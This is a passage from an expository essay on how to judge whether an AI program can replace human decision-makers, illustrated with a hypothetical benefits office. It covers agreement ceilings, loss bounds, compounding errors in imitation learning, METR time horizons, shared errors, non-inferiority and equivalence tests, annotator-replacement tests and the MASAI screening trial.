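Something similar happens in real offices like the invented one. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* cites a systematic review of 23 studies from 12 countries, which found that experts' judgements of how much a claimant can work had low to fair reproducibility, and that evaluations using a structured approach were more reproducible. So the ceiling depends partly on how the office organises its work. If two examiners agree on only 85% of applications because the guidance is vague, the manager could lower the program's threshold to 85%, or she could first rewrite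 the guidance, which would help applicants even if she never buys the program.

Even a program that reaches the ceiling can disagree with people in a worse way than they disagree with each other. Suppose two examiners differ on 10% of applications, more or less at random, and the program also differs from each examiner on 10%. These rates would be the same even if all the program's disagreements concerned applicants with foreign payslips, so the office would have to check who the disagreements affect as well as how many there are.

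A good score on one task also does not carry over to the next. The participants in the survey study also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The most detailed simulations predicted their choices with an average error of 0.29, no better than the 0.27 of the demographic simulations. The participants' own second attempt differed from their first by 0.21 on average. The simulations behaved more like someone maximising their earnings than like the people they were imitating.

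### What a disagreement can cost

Agreement rates count disagreements without considering what follows from them. A simple bound connects the two. Suppose the loss from a decision on an application is never less than zero or more than some amount M. When the program and the examiners make the same decision, the loss is the same. When they differ, the losses differ by at most M. If they differ on a fraction d of applications, then

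|expected loss with the program − expected loss with the examiners| ≤ d × M

per application.

Suppose the program matches the examiners 99% of the time, so d is 0.01, and the office decides 12,000 applications a year. If the applications are for bus passes, a wrong decision might cost at most 50, mostly in fares the applicant pays before she gets it corrected. The program can then add at most 0.50 per application to the expected losses, or 6,000 a year. If the applications are for emergency housing, a wrongful refusal could put a family on the street, a harm the office might value at 20,000. The bound is then 200 per application, or 2.4 million a year, so a match rate that is easily good enough for bus passes could be ruinous for emergency housing.

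The manager can also use the bound in reverse to choose a threshold. If she will accept an extra expected loss of e per application, it is enough that d is no more than e/M. If e is 2, 96% agreement is enough for bus passes and 99.99% is enough for emergency housing. She can defend these percentages, which she could not do for her original 95%. But confirming a rate of 99.99% would take a very large trial, so agreement is an impractical measure for emergency housing.

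The bound describes the worst case, in which the program makes the most expensive possible error every time it disagrees with the examiners. The same bound applies to savings, since the program could save the office up to d × M per application if the examiners are wrong whenever the two differ. High agreement therefore guarantees that little will change, but a program that often disagrees with the examiners isn't necessarily worse than they are.

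The office can tighten the bound by bounding the cost of each kind of disagreement separately. Suppose that in the housing example the program grants 0.9% of applications that the examiners would refuse, at a cost of at most 450 each. Suppose it also refuses 0.1% that they would grant, at a cost of at most 20,000 each. The bound then falls from 200 to 0.009 × 450 + 0.001 × 20,000, or about 24 per application.

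All of this assumes that the office can put a figure on the worst outcome. If a wrongful refusal could lead to someone's death, the manager may prefer a separate condition that rules out certain errors, whatever the average loss. The average also doesn't show who bears the loss, which may be small across 12,000 applicants but fall entirely on 120 of them. And the calculation treats each application as a separate event, which is wrong when one decision affects the next.

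### Long tasks

Many jobs are a series of connected steps. An examiner who handles a claim from start to finish asks for documents, records the applicant's income, calculates the award and sets a date to review it. If a program gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step claim without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 80% of such claims without an error, it would have to get each step right 99.78% of the time.

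Real errors are rarely independent. A careful worker notices and fixes some of her mistakes, so one mistake doesn't necessarily ruin the claim. A program that learned by imitation may instead make further mistakes because of the first.

Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for behaviour cloning, a method that trains a program on records of what an expert did in the situations she faced. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) restates their result that, if the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its total shortfall over H steps can grow in proportion to ε × H², so doubling the number of steps can quadruple the shortfall.

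The reason is that the training records contain only situations the expert got into. After its first mistake, the program may face a situation she never encountered and, with no example to follow, may go wrong at every remaining step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track. With ε at 1% and 100 steps, a mistake at the first step could spoil all 100, a mistake at the second could spoil 99, and so on. The average total is therefore at most 0.01 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 50 spoiled steps. A program that recovered immediately from each mistake would spoil only one on average.

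In the benefits office, a program might record a weekly wage as a monthly one and so calculate an award that is too high. When the payslips arrived, it might treat them as evidence of undeclared income. The examiners' files would contain few examples of how to recover from this mistake, because examiners seldom made it. A trial that gave the program correct information before each step would never reveal the problem, so the office has to test the program on whole claims.

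Errors don't always compound this badly. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster et al., 2024) shows that when the program chooses from a fixed list of actions, changing the penalty it minimises during training can remove the harmful dependence on the number of steps. Another remedy is to let the program act during training and have the expert show what she would have done in the situations it reaches. Theory suggests that this can't improve the worst case if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, but many teams have reported that it helps in practice.

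Imitation is harder when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, because an imitator almost never copies them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that naturally settles after a disturbance. Expert records that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, having the program commit to several actions at a time and exploring more situations when collecting the expert's examples. Claims processing mostly involves choices from a list, so exponential error growth is more of a concern for robots than for benefits offices.

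### Fifty per cent or eighty per cent

Tests of AI systems on long tasks show how much the required reliability matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve relating the model's success rate to human completion time and reading off where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where the curve crosses 80%.

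METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts its 50% horizon at about sixteen hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and the writer Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the task length by roughly three quarters.

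Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. The objection matters most when the model would replace a person, since a programmer who uses it as an assistant may still save time if half of its attempts work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why it gives no 99% time horizon. To estimate one, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. As a rough calculation, if a model had the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, a 50% horizon of sixteen hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of about fourteen minutes.

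The five-hour figure is close to the four hours that Naam reads from the chart, but the assumption of constant risk is doubtful for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. The fourteen-minute figure falls between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes, so it should not be taken as an estimate.

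The horizons are also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with the tasks it used, and the 50% figure for Mythos is right at that limit. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated twelve hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an office could tell in advance which tasks the model always completes, it could hand those over and keep the others. If it can't, running the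 model again won't help with the tasks it always fails.

METR mostly calculates the human times from attempts in which the person succeeded, so a 50% horizon of sixteen hours doesn't measure how often a human would fail at the same task. The people were skilled contractors with little background on the particular task, and METR says someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

Performance on tests like these may also overstate what the models can do at work. Naam compares the chart with data from inside AI companies, where models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. This large gap can't be attributed to a single cause, because the models, the tasks and the ways of estimating human time all differ. METR itself says its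 tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, in its November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly but remained weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A manager who wants to replace people in work that requires judgement therefore can't rely on a time horizon measured mainly on software tasks with checkable answers.

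### Shared errors

So far the program has replaced a single examiner. An office or a whole country may instead replace many people with one program, and then it matters whether errors coincide.

Suppose each examiner wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants, and a refused applicant can try again with a different examiner. If three examiners err independently, all three will wrongly refuse the same person once in 1,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A program that also wrongly refuses 10%, and always decides the same file in the same way, will refuse 100 in 1,000 qualified applicants no matter how often they apply. A majority vote among three independent examiners would reduce wrongful refusals to 28 in 1,000, but a vote among three copies of the program would leave them at 100.

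Human errors aren't fully independent, because examiners share training and guidance. If half of the 10% were people whom every examiner misjudges, about 50 in 1,000 would fail all three times. The program would still be worse, but by a factor of two instead of a hundred. The manager can estimate the real figure by giving the same files to several examiners, which she needs to do anyway to find the human ceiling.

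Shared errors can also harm the organisations that make them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor, who sells the same one to both firms. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either human's. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

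Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever the other firm does. They also proved that, at that same level, the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their human evaluators.

One condition is that when two independent rankings have different first choices, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. This makes a fresh opinion valuable to the firm that hires second. If both firms use the same list, the second firm gets that list's second choice. An independent evaluator would reassess everyone who is left, and might put first someone the shared list had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which can either take the second name on yesterday's list or meet again and make a new one. The other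 condition is that the firm hiring second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because a better candidate is then more likely to remain.

The theorem doesn't show that shared algorithms always make hiring worse. If the algorithm ranked candidates perfectly, the two firms would hire the two best, and no human evaluators could improve on that. The danger is greatest when the algorithm is only modestly better than the people it replaces. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much total welfare a hiring market can lose in a related model. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model, but doesn't settle whether the same is true in others.

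Neither result applies directly to the benefits office, which doesn't compete with anyone for a limited number of applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention a simpler harm that does apply. If every employer or lender uses the same algorithm, someone it misjudges may be rejected by all of them. This harm may not show up in total welfare, because employers can fill all their jobs with good people while turning down the same few candidates everywhere. A wrongly refused benefits applicant faces the same problem if the program also decides her second application, or if the neighbouring town uses it too.

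Buying programs from different vendors may not restore independence. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same papers by AI reviewers built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two criticisms from different humans. Much of this overlap may be correct criticisms that any good reviewer should make, so it doesn't measure shared error. But the scientists identified 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers that humans did not share, such as losing track of material across long papers and their supplements.

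Of the criticisms made by the AI reviewer built on GPT-5.2, 60.0% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would have left the variety of criticisms almost unchanged. But three AI reviewers together made only 46.3% of the criticisms that the human reviewers had made. A program can therefore be good enough to replace one member of a panel but not all three, so a replacement criterion has to state how many people the program may replace.

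## Statistical tests for replacing a human

Once the office has chosen a measure, it still has to decide what it can conclude from a score in a limited trial. Finding no significant difference between the program and the humans doesn't show that the program is as good as the humans, though people often conclude that it does. The smaller the trial, the more likely it is to miss a real difference, so this mistake favors programs tested in small trials.

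*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, brief disturbances of sleep visible in brain-wave recordings, with and without help from a program. The F1 score, a common measure for such work, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real events that a scorer finds with the share of the scorer's marks that are correct. Suppose that in a study of this size the program scores 0.51, the eight people average 0.57, and a test for a difference gives p = 0.15. If the program were really level with the average scorer, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 15% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if p is below 0.05, so this one is not significant, but that does not show that the program matches the experts.

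With eight scorers and an ordinary t-test, those figures give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 below the human average to about 0.03 above it. The study is too small to tell whether the program is slightly better than the scorers or much worse.

The mistake is worse in smaller trials. If the examiners in the benefits office decide 19 out of 20 applications correctly and the program decides 15 out of another 20 correctly, the difference is not significant (p = 0.18). A vendor who wanted to report "no significant difference" between the program and the examiners could do so by testing as few applications as possible.

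The result also depends on the reference standard. Kraft and colleagues' program significantly outperformed the unaided scorers on the clinical standard they had used to train it. They also built a second standard from the combined marks of several people. A program has an advantage on the standard it learned from, so a claim that it beats experts should always name the standard.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

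Non-inferiority and equivalence tests reverse the burden of proof. They start by assuming that the program is not good enough, and it passes only if the data make that assumption untenable. Both depend on the margin that the office has set. If D is the program's accuracy minus the examiners' accuracy and δ is the margin, the tests differ in what they try to rule out:

- A test for a difference tries to rule out D = 0.
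- A non-inferiority test tries to rule out D ≤ −δ, meaning that the program is worse by the margin or more.
- An equivalence test tries to rule out both D ≤ −δ and D ≥ δ. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one for each limit, and to require the program to pass both.

The office can read the results from a 95% confidence interval for D. The program counts as non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −δ. Under this rule, a program that is worse than the human by δ or more has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The program counts as equivalent if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. The table shows four possible results with a margin of two percentage points.

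| 95% interval for D, in points | Significant difference | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −6 to +3 | No | No | No |
| −1 to +1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1.5 to −0.5 | Yes, program worse | Yes | Yes |
| +3 to +5 | Yes, program better | Yes | No |

Neither of the first two results is statistically significant, but only the second gives the office any reason to replace an examiner. In the third, the program is demonstrably worse than the examiners but still passes, because the office said in advance that it would accept a loss of that size.

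Under these tests, a small trial makes it harder for the vendor's program to pass. Suppose the examiners and the program each decide 1,000 different applications, and a panel finds 93% of the decisions correct in both groups. The interval for D is then about −2.2 to +2.2 points, so the program fails a two-point margin even though it scored the same as the examiners. For an equally accurate program to have an 80% chance of passing, the office would need about 2,600 applications in each group. It could use fewer if the program and the examiners decided the same applications, because they would usually be right or wrong on the same ones.

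No statistical method can supply the margin itself, which depends on what the replacement is for.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

All of this assumes that somebody can say which decisions are correct, but for many tasks researchers have only the judgements of several people who don't always agree. Research teams face this problem when they use language models instead of human annotators to label data. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model may replace the annotators. It compares the model with each annotator in turn, using the remaining annotators as the standard.

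In the benefits office, three examiners and the program might each decide the same 100 applications. The test then has six steps.

1. Leave out one examiner.
2. For each application, count how many of the remaining examiners agree with the program, and how many agree with the examiner left out. Whichever of the two has more agreement is better on that application. If the counts are equal, it is a tie.
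3. Work out the share of applications on which the program is at least as good as the examiner, ρ_f, and the share on which the examiner is at least as good as the program, ρ_h. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the examiner's share, and test whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε. If it is, the program "beats" that examiner.
5. Repeat this for each examiner, and correct for the number of tests.
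6. Pass the program if it beats at least half of the examiners.

The comparison in step 4 is a non-inferiority test, and the allowance is its margin. Calderon and colleagues justify the allowance on the grounds that a program saves money and labour.

Suppose the program is better than the first examiner on 12 of the 100 applications, the examiner is better on 18, and 70 are ties. Then ρ_f is 0.82 and ρ_h is 0.88. To test the difference, give each application a value d of 1 if the examiner was better, −1 if the program was better and 0 for a tie. The average of d is 0.06 and its standard deviation, s, is 0.547. The test statistic is

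t = (average of d − ε) / (s/√n)

With ε = 0.2, t is (0.06 − 0.2)/0.0547, or about −2.6, and p is about 0.006, so the program "beats" the examiner. With ε = 0.1, t is about −0.7 and p is about 0.23, so it doesn't. The word "beats" is misleading, because the examiner did better on more applications than the program did. The result at ε = 0.2 shows only that the program isn't too much worse.

The correction in step 5 is needed because each extra test gives the program another chance to win by luck. The recommended method, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, ranks the p-values and applies a stricter limit to each than the usual 0.05. With three examiners, the program beats all of them if the largest p-value is at most 0.027. Otherwise, it beats two if the second-smallest is at most 0.018, or one if the smallest is at most 0.009. The win over the first examiner, at 0.006, would therefore count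 whatever the other two results. The program would still need to beat another examiner, because one out of three is less than half.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of human-labelled data. On nine of the sets, at least one model passed under at least one prompting method. Success varied widely within a single job. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, such as how many colours were present, but the models struggled to judge asymmetry and irregular borders. An office that tested only the overall decision could miss a similar weakness, for example in assessing self-employed income.

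### How the allowance changes the verdict

An allowance of 0.2 is large. A program can do worse than the examiner on nearly 20 more applications in every 100 than it does better on, and still pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the humans are trusted experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for casual online workers. Experts cost more, so replacing them saves more money. They are also more reliable, while unreliable workers are easier to beat and so call for a smaller allowance. This reasoning suits a research team that pays for the labels and bears the consequences of bad ones. In the benefits office the applicants would bear the consequences, so the examiners' salaries are a poor reason for a larger allowance.

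The code-review benchmark *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on this number. It tested programs that look for bugs in proposed software changes. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each comment from these programs had found the known bug, made another valid point or was noise. To check these judgments, three expert developers labelled 60 comments, and the model matched the majority of the experts on 71.7% of them.

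With three experts, any model can beat only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them. The model beat 67% of the experts at ε = 0.3 and 100% at ε = 0.5. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the model can justifiably replace an individual expert when ε is at least 0.3.

Even a good program can score 0% when the allowance ε is small. Suppose a program is exactly as good as each expert because it does better on 12 of the 60 comments, worse on 12 and ties on the rest. It would beat none of the three experts with ε = 0 or ε = 0.1, but all of them with ε = 0.2. A low score at a small ε therefore doesn't prove that the program is bad, because the trial may have been too small.

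A large allowance can make the test too easy to pass. At ε = 0.5, a program that is never better than the human can pass a large enough trial even if the human is better on just under half of the cases. Calderon and colleagues found that with allowances above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset in their data, so the office learns little from a pass at that level. The 67% in the code-review study was obtained at the edge of the useful range and above the 0.2 recommended for experts, so it is weak support for replacing an expert. The office should set the allowance before the trial, so that nobody can choose one that gives the result they want, and should also publish the results for smaller allowances.

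### Blending into a panel

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether a program can join a group of human annotators without changing how well the group agrees. Their procedure, which they call a Statistical Turing Test, doesn't require anyone to converse with the program or guess which annotator it is.

The procedure starts with a group of people who have labelled the same items. Researchers measure the group's agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of people. They then replace each person in turn with the program and recalculate alpha. They repeat these calculations on many random resamples of the items (bootstrapping). The program passes if an equivalence test shows that the average alpha with the program is close enough to the alpha of the all-human group.

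To set the margin, a second group of people labels the same items. The margin is some fraction, such as a half, of the difference in alpha between the two human groups. This ties the margin to variation that people already tolerate, but it also makes it depend on chance. If the two groups happened to have the same alpha, the margin would be zero and no program could pass.

He and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on two tasks. For film ratings, alpha was 0.199 both with and without the model, and the model passed. For judging whether politicians' statements were true, alpha was 0.098 for the humans and 0.100 with the model, a difference far smaller than the margin of 0.034. The model still failed, because the results varied too much for the test to rule out a difference larger than the margin.

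The researchers take the failure as evidence that the model can't imitate the way people check facts, and they do show that it avoided the labels "true" and "false" more than people did. But failing an equivalence test doesn't prove a difference. The group was also so large that when they replaced one of its 43 members with random labels, alpha fell only from 0.098 to 0.090. The random labels failed the test too, but came closer to passing than the model did, with a deciding p-value of 0.092 compared with the model's 0.155.

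The test also measures uncertainty as if the resamples were separate observations, and on the film ratings the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose. Resampling the same 100 films more often adds no evidence, so it shouldn't help a program pass.

### AltRA-Test

The two tests described so far need the same people to label all the items. Few offices work that way, since each application normally goes to whichever examiner is free. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human decisions on each case, but the people making them can differ from case to case.

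In each round, this non-inferiority test resamples the cases and draws three human decisions for each. It calculates the chance-corrected agreement of these all-human panels, R_h. Then it replaces one of the three decisions, chosen at random, with the program's and calculates the agreement of the mixed panels, R_m. The program passes if R_m is greater than R_h minus a margin in at least about 95% of the rounds.

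With panels of three, the margin is

margin = c × (1 − R_h)

where 1 − R_h is the humans' disagreement. The default value of c is 0.1, so the program may raise disagreement by at most 10%. If the examiners' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panels must stay above 0.56. If the examiners' agreement is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. For larger panels the margin shrinks in proportion, because replacing one member of ten changes less than replacing one of three.

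The rule is a little more generous than it sounds because the program is only one of the panel's three members. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the program, so a 10% rise in the panel's disagreement means the program can disagree with examiners roughly 15% more often than they disagree with each other.

Omar and colleagues chose the 10% default using simulations in which they knew the correct answers. With 200 cases, the test passed 98% of the simulated programs that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. At any given rate of wrong passes, it passed more of the more accurate programs than the Alternative Annotator Test did.

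They then tried 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard instructions, which asked the model to reason step by step, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. When each model could use whichever instructions worked best, 95 passed. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because having up to five attempts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when judging persuasiveness.

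### Why a better program can fail

An equivalence test can reject a program because it is better than the humans. Suppose half of all applications deserve a grant, each examiner is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two examiners then agree on 74.5% of applications. A program that is right 97% of the time agrees with each examiner on 82.9%, because it makes fewer errors. Replacing one examiner in a panel of three with this program raises the panel's chance-corrected agreement from 0.49 to 0.60.

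AltRA-Test's margin in this example is 0.05. The program raises agreement, so with enough cases it passes. An equivalence test with the same margin would fail it, because the panel's agreement has risen by more than twice the margin. The Statistical Turing Test would also fail a program that is noticeably more reliable than the other panel members, because it checks whether the program can be told apart from them.

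The same thing happens with real data. On the restaurant reviews, human agreement was 0.72, and panels with one of the models reached 0.77 to 0.79. All 11 models passed AltRA-Test, but an equivalence test with the same margin, about 0.03, would have rejected all of them. Of the 71 passes under the standard instructions, 49 came from models that increased the panel's agreement.

| Test | What it compares | Type of test | Margin | A program much better than the humans |
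| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative Annotator Test | Program and each human, by agreement with the remaining humans | Non-inferiority | Fixed allowance, usually 0.1 to 0.2 | Can pass |
| Statistical Turing Test | Agreement of a human group with and without the program | Equivalence | Fraction of the gap between two human groups | Can fail |
| AltRA-Test | Agreement of random panels with and without the program | Non-inferiority | 10% of the humans' disagreement | Can pass |

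Non-inferiority is the sensible choice for deciding benefits claims, since more reliable decisions harm no applicant. Equivalence makes sense when the program must reproduce the variation between people. For example, a program that answers a survey in place of the public would mislead if it made the public look more united than it is. Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of their test for such purposes.

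### Agreement with peers and real outcomes

All three annotator tests use other people's decisions as the standard. Medicine can sometimes use a better standard, because a disease that a doctor misses may become apparent later. The MASAI trial, in Sweden's breast-screening programme, relied on this to test software that examines mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to screening with a program that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the program group, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program therefore replaced the second radiologist on most mammograms and only assisted the first. The number of readings fell by about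 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so they had to show that the rate with the software was less than 1.2 times the rate without it. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The software passed because the upper limit of that interval was below 1.2.

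The p-value for a difference between the two groups was 0.41, which on its own proves no more than the p-value in the sleep example. The trial supports the replacement because its confidence interval excludes the shortfall the researchers had ruled unacceptable. The trial wouldn't have shown equivalence with a 20% margin, because the data are also consistent with a reduction of about a third in interval cancers.

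In MASAI, screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. An agreement test could have given a different impression. If the software flags a cancer that two radiologists would have overlooked, the test counts a disagreement, even though the patient benefits. It counts a success when the software misses a cancer that the radiologists would also have missed. Interval cancers reveal at least some of these shared mistakes.

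The trial doesn't show that the software could read mammograms alone, since a radiologist read every one. It also needed over 100,000 women and two years of follow-up, whereas an annotator test often needs only about 100 cases. The benefits office could run a similar trial by randomly assigning applications to examiners or the program and counting the refusals that a tribunal later overturns. But outcomes are a better standard than agreement only if errors are discovered, and this count would miss everyone who was wrongly refused and never appealed. The comparison would also be unfair if people were less likely to appeal refusals from one group than from the other.

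### Conformity and correctness

A critic could say that the annotator tests measure conformity, since a program does well by agreeing with the humans, whether or not they are right. Calderon and colleagues themselves proved a theorem that supports this criticism: when answers fall into categories, a program that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score on their measure.

For example, three examiners might all refuse a claim because they have misread the same rule, while the program correctly grants it. Whichever examiner the test leaves out, the other two agree with that examiner and disagree with the program, so the program loses all three comparisons on this claim. If the misreading affects enough claims, the program fails the test even though it makes better decisions than the examiners.

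Conformity can also be easy to fake. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that when one answer is very common, a program that always gives it can pass because most cases are ties. If three examiners at the benefits office all refuse the same 5 of 100 applications, a program that grants everything ties with each of them on 95 and loses on 5. With an allowance of 0.2, t is about −6.8, so the program easily passes against every examiner. It also passes with an allowance of 0.1.

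To fix this, they propose giving more weight to cases with rare answers, so that refusals and grants count equally overall. The program that grants everything then matches or beats an examiner on half of the weighted cases, while the examiner matches or beats the program on all of them, so the program falls short by 0.5 and fails. The office should use this version whenever one decision is much more common than the other. AltRA-Test already has some protection because it corrects for chance, but its margin grows as human agreement falls. In simulations, programs that answered at random began to pass once human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

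In reply to the broader objection, they concede that the test can't detect errors that the program shares with the humans, but they intend it for tasks with no independent answer to check, where people's shared judgement is the best available guide to the right answer. Calderon and colleagues take a similar view, and advise using experts as the annotators wherever possible. If the correct answers are known, they recommend comparing the program and each human with those answers, with an allowance of zero if the aim is to show that the program outperforms people.

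Omar and colleagues also checked whether passing AltRA-Test correlates with accuracy. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, contains small photographs that people sorted into categories, and the correct categories are known. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

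This is good evidence that agreement can stand in for correctness when people are nearly always right, as they are at recognising everyday objects, but it is weaker evidence for harder judgements. In further simulations, Omar and colleagues made the humans and the program tend to make the same mistakes, and the test still passed fewer than 5% of the programs that were less accurate than the humans. The test can therefore compare the program with the humans fairly even if both are wrong about the same cases. But the office can't use it to detect those shared mistakes, so a program that reproduces a long-standing misreading of the rules can pass.

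Agreement with the majority can also hide disagreement with a minority. On a dataset about whether a chatbot's replies are safe, four models passed AltRA-Test with panels drawn from all the annotators. Omar and colleagues then ran the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. An office whose examiners come from similar backgrounds couldn't run this check on its own staff. Adding more examiners from the same backgrounds to the trial would make the result look more certain without showing whether people from other groups would disagree.

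## Which human performance sets the standard

The tests in the last section compare a program with whichever people take part in the trial, so the choice of participants can determine the result before anyone collects data.

Suppose senior staff at the benefits office check a large sample of decisions. They find that the program is right 94% of the time and the examiners are right 93% of the time on average. The office could compare the program with any of these:

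- The average worker: the examiners' average is 93%, so the program passes.
- The worker the office would actually hire: if agency staff who are right 88% of the time would otherwise fill the vacancies, the program passes easily.
- A careful and competent worker: an examiner who is rested, follows the guidance and has time to read the file might be right 96% of the time, so the program fails.
- The best expert: the office's best examiner is right 98% of the time, so the program fails by more.
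- The written rule: the office could ignore what examiners do and ask whether the program applies the regulations they are meant to follow.

The written rule can conflict with all four human standards. Suppose every examiner accepts documents up to three days late, though the regulations allow no grace period. A program that applied the regulations exactly would refuse applicants whom even the best examiner would have approved. The senior staff can't say which decisions were right until they know whether to judge them by the regulations or by the office's practice.

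### The average of the relevant pool

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that a program should be held to the standard of the average human performer. In his Modified John Henry Test, the program competes against, say, ten average performers on ten tasks, such as translating ten passages. If nobody can measure the results objectively, a panel of perhaps ten experts judges all the work without knowing which of it came from the computer. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. The panel doesn't have to be unanimous, and a more cautious organisation could require a larger majority.

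In the American folk story, John Henry raced a steam drill at hammering holes in rock, won, and died of the effort. Volokh points out that the race was practically pointless. The railroad couldn't hire a whole team of workers as good as John Henry, so it only needed a drill that was more cost-effective than the teams it could hire. He adds that a machine will often be cheaper than a person and will probably keep improving, while average human performance probably won't improve as fast.

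The average has to be taken among the people who would otherwise do the job. A company with billions at stake in a deal may hire first-rate translators, and Volokh thinks it should compare a program with the average first-rate translator. He would likewise compare an AI candidate for the Supreme Court with experienced appellate judges, since they usually get the job.

The relevant pool can be just the examiners the program would replace, rather than the whole current staff. Suppose eight of the office's ten examiners are right 95% of the time and two are right 85% of the time, which gives the 93% average. If the program, which is right 94% of the time, replaces the two weaker examiners, the office's accuracy rises to 94.8%. If it replaces two of the stronger ones, perhaps because they are about to retire, accuracy falls to 92.8%, even though the program is more accurate than the average examiner.

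Ten tasks are also too few to rule out a lucky pass, so the office would need a larger trial and a stated margin.

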